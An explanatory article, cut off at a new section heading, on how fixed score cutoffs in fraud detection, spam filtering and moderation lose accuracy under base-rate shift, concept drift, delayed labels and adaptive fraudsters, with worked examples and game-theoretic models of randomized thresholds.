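# How score thresholds for automatic decisions lose accuracy when cases change or adversaries adapt

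## How score thresholds divide cases between machine and reviewer

Banks, online shops, lenders, email providers and social platforms receive more card payments, loan applications, emails, posts and other cases than people can examine one by one. Many of them therefore use a statistical model to score each case. The score is usually between 0 and 1 and rises with the estimated chance that the case is bad, so a payment that scores 0.97 looks much more like fraud than one that scores 0.02. A routing threshold is a cutoff score that determines whether software settles a case alone or a person reviews it. Operators choose these cutoffs using past cases, so the cutoffs can lose accuracy when the cases change or when people learn which scores pass.

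### The three-band policy

The usual arrangement has two cutoffs. *Microsoft Uses Machine Learning and Optimization to Reduce E-Commerce Fraud*, the company's account of its own fraud system, describes the conventional policy: approve transactions below a low cutoff, reject those above a high one, and send the rest to human agents. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, writes the same rule for a payment with score $S$ and cutoffs $\lambda_L$ and $\lambda_H$:

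$$\text{approve if } S \le \lambda_L; \qquad \text{review if } \lambda_L < S < \lambda_H; \qquad \text{block if } S \ge \lambda_H.$$

Two cutoffs divide scores into an approve band, a review band and a block band. New designs keep this division. *Trusted financial data for agentic commerce* (2026), for example, proposes a payment system in which each institution sets its own two cutoffs.

Microsoft estimates that one manual review costs $3 to $20 and makes the customer wait an extra two to six hours. It cut its yearly volume from about 550,000 reviews to 240,000 between 2016 and 2018, and it had no manual review for Xbox purchases. Elsewhere, the number of available reviewers limits the width of the middle band. *FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes a system in production at Amazon that works under limits such as a maximum number of investigations.

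When the score is a true probability, the cutoff should depend on the costs of each kind of error. For a yes-or-no choice, *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026), a paper on models that return a probability for each possible decision, gives the rule that an operator should act against a case when its score is at least $C_{FP}/(C_{FP}+C_{FN})$, where $C_{FP}$ is the cost of acting against a good case and $C_{FN}$ is the cost of letting a bad one through. If a wrongful block costs nine times as much as a missed fraud, the cutoff is 0.9. Butler and colleagues also account for the order's price, the profit margin, the cost of an investigation and the cost of annoying an honest customer, so their cutoff is a curve with a different tolerated score at each price. The discussion from here on assumes that an operator has chosen the initial cutoff sensibly, using past data.

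### A million payments

Suppose a company handles 1,000,000 payments, of which 1% are fraud. Of the fraudulent payments, 15% fall in the approve band, 25% in the review band and 60% in the block band. Of the legitimate ones, 95% fall in the approve band, 4.9% in the review band and 0.1% in the block band. The percentages are hypothetical, and they give these counts:

| | Approve band | Review band | Block band | All |
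|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 1,500 | 2,500 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Legitimate | 940,500 | 48,510 | 990 | 990,000 |
| Total | 942,000 | 51,010 | 6,990 | 1,000,000 |

The base rate is the share of incoming cases that are truly bad, here 1%. The true positive rate of a cutoff is the share of bad cases that score above it. It is 60% for the high cutoff and 85% for the low cutoff, because the scores above the low cutoff include both the review band and the block band. The false positive rate is the share of good cases that score above the cutoff, which is 0.1% for the high cutoff and 5% for the low one.

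Precision, the share of blocked cases that are truly bad, measures how far an operator can trust a block. Of the 6,990 blocked payments, 6,000 are fraud, so precision is 85.8%. The high cutoff stops only one honest payment in a thousand, but honest payments outnumber fraud 99 to 1, so about one blocked payment in seven is honest. Precision therefore changes with the base rate, even if the true and false positive rates stay the same.

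Deng similarly defines the error of each automatic band as the share of fraud among approved payments and the share of legitimate payments among blocked ones. In the example these errors are 0.16% and 14.2%, and whether they are acceptable depends on the operator's limits. In trials on several datasets, Deng allowed 2% fraud in the approve band for some datasets and 0.1% for another, and 5% legitimate cases in the block band. The company in the example would meet the 2% limit but exceed the 0.1% and 5% limits.

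About one payment in twenty in the review band is fraud. At $3 to $20 each, the 51,010 reviews cost between $153,000 and just over $1 million. The example leaves out reviewers' mistakes, which also vary with what the model sends them. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2018) reports that review teams at Microsoft found fraud harder to detect when fewer fraudulent payments reached them.

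A score is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that nine in ten of the cases scored 0.9 are bad. The usual test sorts predictions into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share that proved correct, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Allahyar and colleagues report an average gap of 2.1% for their largest model on a public leaderboard's tests, where 97.3% of the predictions with confidence above 0.9 were correct. A score can rank cases correctly without being calibrated. If every score were halved, the order would stay the same, but a cutoff of 0.9 would block nothing.

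### Three ways in which the cases change

A calibration figure holds for the mix of cases it was measured on. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways that mix can change: in the features of the cases, in the share of each label, or in the relation between features and label.

Under covariate shift, the mix of cases changes, but a case with given features is as likely to be bad as before. A shop that starts to sell in a second country sees more foreign cards, though they are no riskier than before. A platform sees far more political posts in the month before an election, but a post with given wording is as likely as ever to break the rules. Such a shift would be harmless if the score captured everything relevant about each case, but real scores group together cases with different risks. Suppose half the payments with a score of 0.9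 are electronics orders, 95% of them fraud, and half are travel bookings, 85% of them fraud. Overall, 90% of these payments are fraud, which matches the score. If travel bookings grow to nine tenths of the group, the share of fraud falls to 86%, although neither kind of payment has become safer.

In label shift, the base rate changes, but good cases and bad cases each look the same as before. For example, a criminal group might sell a large batch of stolen card numbers, raising fraud from 1% to 2% of payments, while the fraudulent purchases follow the same patterns as before. A spam campaign might also triple the share of spam among a platform's comments, using the kind of text that the platform's filter has always caught.

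In concept drift, the relationship between a case's features and its true label changes. For example, an unfamiliar device may be a good sign of a stolen card until a phone maker releases a popular model and thousands of existing customers switch to it. In moderation, a harmless word can become a slur, or a platform can change its rules so that a post it allowed last month is now a violation.

The categories overlap. Žliobaitė (2010), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, an early overview of the field, points to Bayes' rule, by which the chance that a case is bad, given its features, depends on the base rate and on how good and bad cases look:

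$$P(\text{bad} \mid x) = \frac{P(\text{bad})\,p(x \mid \text{bad})}{p(x)}.$$

When the base rate rises, a payment with the same features is more likely to be fraud, even in a pure label shift. Žliobaitė concludes that the common distinction between "real" drift in $P(\text{bad} \mid x)$ and "virtual" drift in the appearance of the classes has little practical importance. For cutoffs, though, it helps to distinguish label shift from other kinds of drift. If only the base rate has changed, a score that ranked payments correctly by risk still does, and the operator has to correct the scale. After concept drift, the ranking itself may be wrong, and moving the cutoff can't fix that.

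Changes can be sudden, gradual or recurring, and Žliobaitė notes that the first cases of a gradual change are easy to mistake for random noise. Sadeghian and colleagues warn that an error-rate alarm may not distinguish a real change from an upstream fault that corrupts the features, and that adapting the model to the corrupted data makes matters worse.

### Changes that the policy provokes

A holiday season changes the mix of payments regardless of where the cutoffs are, whereas fraudsters respond to the cutoffs themselves. According to *Microsoft Uses Machine Learning and Optimization to Reduce E-Commerce Fraud*, they try to avoid detection by any fraud system and change their methods as soon as it becomes good at stopping them. One way they do this is by submitting test cases to learn which ones a system lets through. Butler and colleagues describe people who "poke" around for holes, after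 which fraud clusters just on the passing side of the boundary. They illustrate this clustering with a sketch, so it is treated here more as the operators' experience than as a measurement. They did, however, build their system around it. When the model updates, newly labelled orders near the boundary get more weight, and the weight falls exponentially with distance.

In the payment example, suppose fraudsters learn to get 30% of fraud into the approve band, up from 15%. Missed fraud doubles from 1,500 payments to 3,000, but the approve band grows only 0.16%, from 942,000 to 943,500, which is too little to notice by watching volumes. This is concept drift, because payments with those features have become riskier, and the company's own choice of cutoff is part of the cause. If the company lowers the cutoff, the fraudsters have a reason to adapt again.

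Microsoft found that card-issuing banks accept fewer payments from a merchant, including legitimate ones, as its chargebacks (money returned to cardholders who dispute payments) rise. It estimates that bank acceptance falls by roughly 15 percentage points for each percentage point of chargebacks. That estimate rests on a correlation of about −0.98 in the company's own data, which is strong but does not by itself rule out a common cause. If the effect is real, a merchant whose low cutoff lets fraud through will later lose legitimate sales.

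### Labels that come late or never

Label delay is the time between a decision and the arrival of its true outcome. In *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022) measured the time between the first fraud on a card and the blocking of that card in a working system. About 1% of the compromised cards were blocked within an hour and 30% within a day, but blocking most of them took up to a week or ten days. Some cardholders report a fraud only weeks later.

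Recent records therefore show too little fraud. Li and colleagues explain that Microsoft's database marks every payment as not fraudulent by default and changes the entry only if a chargeback arrives. When half the chargebacks have arrived, the database shows only 750 of the 1,500 missed frauds in the example. Operators who use recent data underestimate fraud, but if they wait for complete data, they work from old patterns. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the interval between decision and label a "blind period" and estimates that six months or more can pass between the first suspicion of a problem and its confirmation.

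Some cases never receive a label. A blocked payment cannot lead to a chargeback, so the 990 honest customers in the block band leave the same record as the 6,000 fraudsters unless someone investigates. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes this problem from delay. An error estimate from the available labels only lags behind the true error if neither the delay nor which labels arrive depends on the model or on the label. But when the model's decisions determine which labels arrive, the estimate is biased, and waiting for more labels does not remove the bias.

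Deng proves that an operator cannot establish the current error rate from existing records alone, even with all the scores, all the features and every label that has arrived. The proof compares two scenarios that both match these records, one in which every automatic decision still awaiting its label is correct and one in which every such decision is wrong. The operator therefore has to add an assumption about how fast the risk can change. Even a modest limit on the pace of change rules out this extreme pair of scenarios, but the limit has to come from outside the current records.

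### What decay means

A cutoff decays when it stays the same but the error rate the operator chose it for changes. In the example, the low cutoff decays when fraudsters double the fraud in the approve band, which raises the band's error from 0.16% to 0.32%. If fraudulent and legitimate payments both double, the cutoff does not decay, because every error rate stays the same, but reviewers have 102,020 cases instead of 51,010. A cutoff can also stop suiting a company without decaying, for example when the company hires more investigators and wants to review more orders. Butler and colleagues treat such changes in business limits separately from changes in fraud.

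Several kinds of evidence bear on how this happens, and they can establish different things. Theory shows what follows from stated assumptions, such as that fraudsters know the cutoff and can spend money or effort to shift their scores, but not how often those assumptions hold. In experiments, researchers change the data or the attacker on purpose and count errors against known labels. This isolates causes, but only for the shifts the researchers chose. Field records from spam filters, payment firms and platforms cover real adversaries over years, but they are mostly limited to outcomes that operators could observe given their own decisions and chose to publish. The 2020 pandemic served as a natural experiment because it changed shopping, borrowing and posting within weeks for reasons unrelated to any cutoff, but so much changed at once that the separate effects are hard to distinguish. Tests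 of monitoring methods measure how early an operator could notice falling accuracy before the labels arrive, and how many false alarms would result.

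## What a change in the base rate does to a fixed cutoff

Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, wrote about clinicians who classify patients by whether a test score passes a cutoff. If 90% of the patients on a ward have a disorder, a clinician who diagnoses it in everyone is right 90% of the time, so a test is useful only if it leads to more correct decisions than that. Meehl and Rosen complained that reports on psychological tests "virtually never" gave base rates, so readers could not make this comparison.

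They also noticed their colleagues confusing two probabilities, according to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, a later study of the same mistake. The colleagues mistook the chance that a patient with a disorder shows a certain sign for the chance that a patient with the sign has the disorder. In fraud detection, the first probability is the true positive rate and the second is precision. A cutoff can lose much of its precision while its true positive rate stays the same.

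### Precision from the base rate and two error rates

Let $b$ be the base rate, $T$ the true positive rate of the high cutoff and $F$ its false positive rate. Blocked frauds then make up a share $bT$ of all payments, and blocked honest payments a share $(1-b)F$. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{bT}{bT+(1-b)F}.$$

This formula is Bayes' rule applied to the block band. Vrieze's University of Minnesota lecture, *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem*, gives the same formula under its medical name, "positive predictive value". In the payment example, $b$ is 1%, $T$ is 60% and $F$ is 0.1%, so the formula gives 85.8%, the same result as counting payments.

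Odds make the effect of the base rate easier to see. The odds of fraud are the chance that a payment is fraud divided by the chance that it is honest. Dividing blocked frauds by blocked honest payments gives

$$\text{odds of fraud in the block band}=\frac{b}{1-b}\times\frac{T}{F}.$$

Here $T/F$ is 600. Before scoring, the odds that a payment is fraud are 1 to 99, and a score in the block band multiplies them by 600, to about 6 to 1. In a label shift, this factor stays the same, so the odds in the band rise and fall in proportion to the overall odds of fraud.

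The approve band holds 15% of the frauds and 95% of the honest payments, so a score in this band multiplies the odds of fraud by 0.15/0.95, or about 0.16.

### Opposite failures in the two automatic bands

Suppose the company leaves its cutoffs alone while fraud falls to 0.2% of payments or rises to 3%. If the shift is a pure label shift, a million payments divide as follows:

| | Fraud at 0.2% | Fraud at 1% | Fraud at 3% |
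|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds blocked | 1,200 | 6,000 | 18,000 |
| Honest payments blocked | 998 | 990 | 970 |
| Precision of the block band | 54.6% | 85.8% | 94.9% |
| Frauds approved | 300 | 1,500 | 4,500 |
| Fraud in the approve band | 0.03% | 0.16% | 0.49% |
| Payments sent to review | 49,402 | 51,010 | 55,030 |
| Fraud in the review band | 1.0% | 4.9% | 13.6% |

When fraud falls to 0.2% of payments, nearly half the blocked payments are honest. *Measuring people's covariational reasoning in Bayesian situations*, a study of how people think through such changes, explains why with the example of a breathalyser. If fewer drivers are drunk, the device produces fewer correct positives and more false ones, so a positive result is less likely to be correct. In the payment example, false positives rise only from 990 to 998, so honest customers as a group are treated almost as before, but the company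 stops 1,200 frauds instead of 6,000.

When fraud rises to 3%, the block band becomes more accurate and the approve band less accurate. The company approves 4,500 frauds instead of 1,500, so its losses triple that month. If it tracks only the precision of its blocks, it will see only an improvement.

Two of the limits Deng used in trials were at most 5% honest payments in the block band and at most 0.1% fraud in the approve band. With these cutoffs, the company meets the first limit only if fraud is above about 3.1% of payments, and the second only if fraud is below about 0.63%. The company can't meet both limits at any base rate, so it would have to move at least one cutoff or get a better model.

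Meehl and Rosen's comparison also applies here. If the company used only the high cutoff and approved every payment below it, it would make 4,990 errors at 1% fraud, against 10,000 if it approved every payment. At 0.2% fraud, it would make 1,798 errors, only slightly fewer than the 2,000 from approving everything. Below about 0.17%, using the cutoff would produce more errors than approving everything. This count gives a wrongful block the same weight as a missed fraud, and if wrongful blocks are worse, the break-even fraud rate is higher.

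Reviewers would notice the change from how often they find fraud, but hardly from their workload. Between the lowest and highest fraud rates, the number of payments in the review band grows by only 11%, while the share that are fraudulent rises from one in a hundred to about one in seven.

The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), a common summary of a model's quality, does not reflect these changes. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so it does not depend on how rare bad cases are. If payments in the same band count as ties, the company's AUC is about 0.91 in every column of the table. An operator who tracks only AUC will see no change while block precision moves between 54.6% and 94.9%.

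### Correcting the scores for a new base rate

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, considers a card issuer that gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing an honest one. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the issuer the full amount, and approving an honest one earns it 2% of the amount. The issuer should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above 15.5%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above 3.8%. These probability thresholds don't depend on how common fraud is, but the score that corresponds to each threshold changes with the base rate.

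Elkan proves a formula for converting the old probability into the new one, assuming that only the base rate has changed. If $p$ is the old probability, $b$ the old base rate and $b'$ the new one, the corrected probability $p'$ satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}.$$

In the formula, the new odds are the old odds times the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old ones. This works because a payment's odds of fraud are the base-rate odds times a second factor, how much more common its features are among frauds than among honest payments. A label shift doesn't change the second factor. Elkan points out that you can't tell from a score how common the features are in either group, but the correction needs only the ratio between the two.

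The payment example gives only totals for each band, so this example uses another company, with a calibrated score and a block cutoff of 0.90. Fraud again falls from 1% to 0.2%, so the new base-rate odds are about 0.198 times the old ones. A score of 0.90 used to mean odds of 9. It now means odds of about 9 × 0.198 = 1.79, or a probability of 0.64, so the company blocks payments scored 0.90 even though they have a 36% chance of being legitimate. To block only payments with a true fraud probability of at least 0.90, the company needs a cutoff at old odds of 9 / 0.198, or about 45, which is a score of about 0.98. If fraud rises to 3% instead, a score of 0.90 means a probability of about 0.96, and the cutoff should fall to about 0.75.

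The same correction matters from a model's first day of use if its training data contained an artificial mix of cases. Because fraud is rare, developers often train a model on equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate payments. A score of 0.90 from such a model corresponds to only about an 8% chance of fraud when 1% of real payments are fraudulent. Elkan considers this a reasonable way to train when nobody yet knows the base rate, as long as the operator corrects the probabilities later.

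*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives the formula for any number of classes. The operator multiplies the probability of each class by the ratio of its new share to its old share, then rescales the results to add up to one. For two classes, this is the same as the odds formula.

All of this assumes that the original scores were accurate probabilities. Applying Elkan's theorem to a badly calibrated score gives a badly calibrated result. Elkan warns about naive Bayes classifiers, which treat features as independent within each class and tend to push their probabilities too close to 0 or 1. They often still rank cases correctly, so Elkan suggests choosing their cutoff by testing different values on data instead of calculating one as if the probabilities were accurate.

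### Estimating an unknown base rate

An operator whose labels arrive weeks late usually does not know the new base rate. Saerens and colleagues show how to estimate it from the scores of new, unlabelled cases using expectation–maximization (EM), a general method that alternates between filling in missing information and refitting an estimate. Saerens and Decaestecker (2022) recall in *The old EM algorithm for quantification learning* that the problem came from classifying the pixels of remote-sensing images to map land cover.

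The procedure starts with the old base rate as its first guess. It corrects every new score to that guess, using the formula above, and takes the average of the corrected scores as the next guess:

$$b^{(s+1)}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}p^{(s)}(x_k).$$

Here $N$ is the number of new cases and $p^{(s)}(x_k)$ is the probability for case $k$, corrected to the guess $b^{(s)}$. The two steps repeat until the guess stops changing. After each round, the new cases are at least as likely under the updated base rate as under the previous one.

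The payment example shows why one round isn't enough. Suppose fraud has fallen to 0.2% and the company gives every payment the old fraud rate of its band as a score: 0.16%, 4.9% or 85.8%. The average of these scores over the new million payments is 0.58%, which is too high because the scores are based on the old fraud rate of 1%. Correcting the scores for a fraud rate of 0.58% and averaging again gives 0.40%. The next two rounds give 0.32% and 0.27%, and the estimates continue down to 0.20%.

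Saerens and colleagues tested EM on artificial data, using a neural network trained on equal numbers of cases from two classes. They applied it to sets of 1,000 cases in which the first class made up from 10% to 90%, and averaged the results of ten runs. When the true share was 10%, EM estimated 14.7%, while an older method, which infers the true share from the share of cases the model flags, estimated 18.1%. When the true share was 20%, the estimates were 21.4% and 24.2%. Both methods erred towards the 50% share in the training data, but EM erred by less.

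When the true share was 10%, correcting the model with the imperfect EM estimate raised its accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%. Correcting with the true share would have raised it to 94.0%. At 40% and 60%, close to the original share of 50%, accuracy was the same with and without correction. The researchers also ran a statistical test for whether the base rate had changed. The result was significant in all ten runs at every changed share and in none at 50%.

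Fraud is much rarer than anything in that experiment, and small errors in the scores matter more when bad cases are rare. In the payment example, if the corrected scores in the approve band were a tenth of a percentage point too high, they would add about 950 frauds to an estimate that should be 2,000.

A more basic weakness is the assumption of a pure label shift. Suppose fraud stays at 1%, but honest customers buy unusual things during a holiday season, so the share of honest payments in the review band doubles from 4.9% to 9.8%. EM can fit the extra middling scores only by raising its estimate of the base rate, which settles at about 1.7%. The company would then correct all its scores upward and block more honest customers, although fraud hasn't changed. The statistical test wouldn't catch this error, because it only compares one base rate with another. With a million payments, it would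 show a highly significant change in the base rate.

### Why correction leaves the ranking alone

The correction multiplies every payment's odds by the same number, so the payments stay in the same order. A company that corrects its scores and keeps a cutoff of 0.90 will block the same payments as one that leaves the scores alone and moves the cutoff to 0.98. Correction lets the company read the scores as probabilities of fraud again and set the cutoff based on its costs. It can't help the company tell apart a fraud and an honest payment that have the same score. The company regains precision by blocking fewer payments, and some of the payments it stops blocking are frauds.

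*Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (Pinelo, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes a field case with no adversary. Their service searches satellite radar images for internal solitary waves, which travel below the ocean surface, and sends likely detections to human experts. Its earlier model was trained on equal numbers of images with and without waves, but only about one in twenty images in the real stream contains a wave. At a cutoff of 0.5, the model's precision was 79% on balanced data and 19% among the images that experts had checked. Raising the cutoff to 0.80 increased precision among the checked images to 46% but reduced the share of waves found from 96% to 82%.

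At the same cutoff, their improved model found 82.7% of waves in both a balanced test set and one with 5% waves, but its precision was 99.6% on the first and 92.7% on the second. By the formula for precision, the change in base rate accounts for the whole difference.

The service then used this model on live images, and in July and August 2026 its precision was 79%. The base rate can't explain that drop. Waves made up 18.6% of the images experts checked in that period, and at the false positive rate of the earlier test, a base rate that high should have raised precision to about 98%. The share of waves the model found also fell, to 67%, and AUC fell from 0.993 to 0.933. Pinelo and colleagues conclude that the model was worse at separating waves from other images in the live stream, a problem that correcting for the base rate can't fix. But the experts did not check a random sample, and if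 the images they checked were harder than those in the test set, part of the drop comes from that selection.

An operator can use comparisons like this one to check why precision has changed. If the true and false positive rates have stayed the same, the cause is a change in the base rate, and the correction applies. If either rate has changed, correcting for the base rate will at best fix part of the problem. The check requires labelled cases that are representative of the stream.

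### When the filter lowers the base rate itself

The filter itself can also lower the base rate, because fraudsters who keep failing may give up or go elsewhere. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues used the term "performative prediction" for settings in which a model's predictions change the data it later receives. Deterrence is a favourable example, but in the records it can look as if the filter is failing.

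Yeh, Lee and Pan describe such a case in *Threat Domain Partitioning and Sorted Rejection Labeling*. The three work at Persona, which sells identity-verification software, and the paper promotes the company's way of evaluating models. In their example, a new model catches stolen identity documents very well, and within hours fraudsters notice and stop using them. The model now catches few attacks, its precision drops, and the company removes it. The fraudsters come back and fraud spikes.

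In an interactive version of the paper, Yeh and colleagues give an example in which the model catches 950 attacks on the first day at 95% precision, which implies that it also flags 50 honest users by mistake. Attacks then decline, but the model still flags 50 honest users a day, so precision drops below 50% once it catches fewer than 50 attacks a day. The figures are illustrative and don't come from a real deployment, but the arithmetic is sound and is the same as in the payment example when fraud falls to 0.2%. Someone who sees only precision on a dashboard can't tell whether the model scared off 95% of attackers or attacks fell by luck.

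The paper also claims that the true positive rate and AUC fall sharply in such a case, but a lower base rate alone doesn't reduce either. If attackers of every kind give up in equal proportion, the model still catches the same share of those who remain. The true positive rate falls only if the attackers the model catches give up at a higher rate than those it misses. Suppose 1,000 people attack, and the model catches the 950 who use stolen documents and misses the 50 who use a better method. If the 950 give up and the 50 continue, the true positive rate goes from 95% to zero, although the model treats every document as it did before. Because the mix of attack methods has changed, this is not a label shift, and the correction formula doesn't apply.

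Correcting the cutoff can do harm even when deterrence reduces all kinds of fraud in equal proportion. Suppose the company with the cutoff of 0.90 has brought fraud down from 1% to 0.2% by blocking at that score. It then uses the formula to move the cutoff to 0.98, which is right for current payments but lets more fraud through, and fraudsters find out. If fraud then returns to 1%, the formula gives 0.90 again. Each correction fits the data it is based on but doesn't account for how fraudsters will respond. To choose a good cutoff, the company would need to know how the base rate depends on it, and a small trial may not show this. If the company relaxes the cutoff for a random 1% of payments, fraudsters who left may never find out, and the trial will make the relaxed cutoff look safer than it is.

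Yeh and colleagues address this by judging a model with measures that don't depend on how common attacks are. Staff review live cases from the highest score down until they have found as many wrongly rejected users as the company will accept, and they set the cutoff at that score. They then measure the share of attacks the model catches at this cutoff in a collection the company maintains, which includes methods attackers have stopped using. Persona typically deploys a model that wrongly rejects 0.1% of users only if it catches at least 60% of the collected attacks. The high cutoff in the payment example would just pass, and it would still pass after fraud fell to 0.2% if the collection stayed the same. The approach's weakness is that a model can score well on the collection while missing an attack that nobody has added yet.

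## The theory of hidden, randomized and moving thresholds

Game theorists predict how fraudsters will respond to a cutoff by specifying an attacker's goal and the money or effort each action takes, then working out what that attacker would do. Their results explain why a fixed cutoff is easy to exploit and what an operator might gain by hiding, randomizing or moving it.

### Classification as a game

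*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes spam filtering, fraud detection and similar tasks as a game between two players. The operator chooses a classifier and gains or loses from its decisions. The adversary gains when a bad case passes, but loses something for each feature it changes to disguise the case. Dalvi and colleagues point out that methods for handling concept drift don't cover this situation, because they let the data change over time but not in response to the classifier.

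The usual solution to such a game is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Dalvi and colleagues prove that one exists in a simple case, where each change the adversary might make either lowers its payoff by one unit or is impossible. Finding an equilibrium is generally infeasible because there are too many possible classifiers. Ten yes-or-no features allow 1,024 different cases, and since a classifier can accept or reject each of them, there are 2 to the power of 1,024 possible classifiers. Dalvi and colleagues therefore study single moves, in which the operator trains a filter on clean data, the adversary finds the best reply to that filter, and the operator finds the best reply to the adversary.

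A known cutoff attracts attacks to its edge because adversaries gain nothing from changing a case more than it needs to pass. Suppose a spam filter adds or subtracts points for each feature of a message, and a spam message scores 2 points above the cutoff. Misspelling a telltale word removes 1.5 points and costs the spammer $1 in lost sales, while adding a harmless word removes 0.5 points and costs 30 cents. Four harmless words bring the score down to the cutoff for $1.20. One misspelling and one harmless word do the same for $1.30, so the spammer adds the four words, provided that getting through is worth more than $1.20. Altered messages therefore end up as close to the passing side of the cutoff as the available changes allow.

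If the operator lowers the cutoff by one point, the disguise costs $1.80. Spammers who earn between $1.20 and $1.80 from a delivered message give up, and the others add two more words. Less spam gets through, but the filter blocks more legitimate mail, and the remaining spam scores just below the new cutoff.

This analysis assumes that each side knows all of the other's costs and that the adversary knows the classifier. Dalvi and colleagues concede that this is unlikely in practice, though they think each side could make a rough guess. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, call the assumption that the attacker has perfect knowledge unrealistic and study how an attacker could learn enough to evade a filter.

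Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, object to the other half of the assumption, that the operator knows what the attacker wants. Their operator simulates many possible attackers with different gains, costs and beliefs, and works out the best disguise for each. These simulations give the probability that a fraudster would turn one kind of payment into another. When a payment arrives, the operator considers every original payment it might be disguising, weighted by these probabilities. For example, a small payment becomes more suspicious if fraudsters are likely to split large ones to avoid notice. An operator who leaves a type of attacker out of the simulations will still misjudge that attacker's disguises.

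### A game of choosing cutoffs

Lisý, Kessl and Pevný, in *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, reduce the game to two numbers, one chosen by each side. In their running example, an attacker guesses passwords on a server. The attacker chooses how many guesses to make per second, and the defender chooses how many login attempts per second trigger an inspection. More guesses give the attacker a better chance of getting in, but a lower threshold makes the defender inspect more people who have just forgotten their passwords.

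Both choices are on a scale from 0 to 1. The defender picks a cutoff $t_d$ and the attacker picks a strength $t_a$. The defender catches the attack if $t_a$ is above $t_d$. The attacker's payoff is

$$u_a=\begin{cases} r(t_a) & \text{if } t_a\le t_d,\\ -p & \text{if } t_a>t_d,\end{cases}$$

where $r$ is the reward, which never falls as strength rises, and $p$ is the penalty for getting caught, such as losing an IP address. An attacker who stays away gets zero.

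The defender also faces attackers who don't adapt, and pays an ordinary cost for errors on them and on honest users:

$$c(t_d)=F(t_d)\,C_{FP}+\bigl(1-T(t_d)\bigr)\,C_{FN}(t_d).$$

As before, $F$ and $T$ are the false and true positive rates. If a strategic attack gets through, it adds $A\,C_{FN}(t_a)$ to the defender's loss, where $A$ is the ratio of strategic attackers to attackers who don't adapt.

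An attacker who knows a fixed cutoff sets $t_a=t_d$ and collects the largest safe reward. Lisý and colleagues let the defender draw the cutoff at random and solve the game in two ways. In the Nash version, both players choose at the same time, and each may randomize. In the Stackelberg version, the defender first commits to a probability for each cutoff. The attacker sees these probabilities but not the draw, then chooses the best attack strength. The Stackelberg version suits a defender whose software the attacker can buy and test, because only the draw has to stay secret.

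Let $D(t)$ be the probability that the drawn cutoff is below $t$. An attack of strength $t$ earns $(1-D(t))\,r(t)-D(t)\,p$ on average, so it doesn't pay if

$$D(t)\ge\frac{r(t)}{r(t)+p}.$$

The defender can therefore deter a strong attack by using a strict cutoff just often enough that the attacker expects to lose.

### A worked example

Lisý and colleagues construct an artificial case to prove that the best mix can require infinitely many cutoffs. The false positive rate at cutoff $t$ is $1-t$, and the true positive rate is $2(1-t)$, capped at 1. Every error costs 1, strategic attackers outnumber the others two to one, the penalty is 1 and the reward is $1+t$. The ordinary cost is then $1-t$ for cutoffs up to 1/2 and $t$ above that, with a minimum of 0.5 at $t=1/2$.

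If the defender uses a single cutoff above zero, strategic attackers get through and add 2 to the loss. The best such cutoff, 1/2, gives a total loss of 2.5. A cutoff of 0 stops all attacks but flags every honest event, for a loss of 1, which is the lowest any single cutoff can achieve.

With a random cutoff, the condition for deterrence becomes

$$D(t)=\frac{t+1}{t+2}.$$

This is 1/2 at $t=0$ and 3/5 at $t=1/2$. The defender uses a cutoff of 0 half the time, spreads another tenth of the probability over the cutoffs between 0 and 1/2, and puts the remaining two fifths on 1/2. Strategic attackers stay away, and the expected cost is

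$$\tfrac12\cdot 1+\int_0^{1/2}\frac{1-t}{(t+2)^2}\,dt+\tfrac25\cdot\tfrac12\approx 0.5+0.077+0.2=0.777.$$

The saving over the best single cutoff is about 22%. The calculation has to assume that an attacker who would exactly break even stays away, and that an attack of zero strength counts as no attack. Without the second assumption, the formula $1+t$ would give the attacker a payoff of 1 for a zero-strength attack, and the deterrence condition would no longer be enough.

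No cutoff up to 1/2 misses any of the attackers who don't adapt, so the entire loss comes from false alarms. The random policy flags about 78% of honest events instead of all of them. This shows the benefit of mixing cutoffs, but no real operator would accept that many false alarms. A simple mix can also be nearly as good as the best one. A defender who uses only the cutoffs 0 and 1/2, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, still deters every attack and has a loss of 0.80.

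The penalty for being caught matters more than how finely the thresholds are mixed. If the penalty falls from 1 to 0.1, the same calculation gives a cost of 0.96, so the saving shrinks from 22% to 4%. An attacker who loses almost nothing when caught has little reason to fear that the threshold drawn will be strict. This may be true of a fraudster with thousands of stolen cards, who loses little when one is refused.

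### Savings on real detection curves

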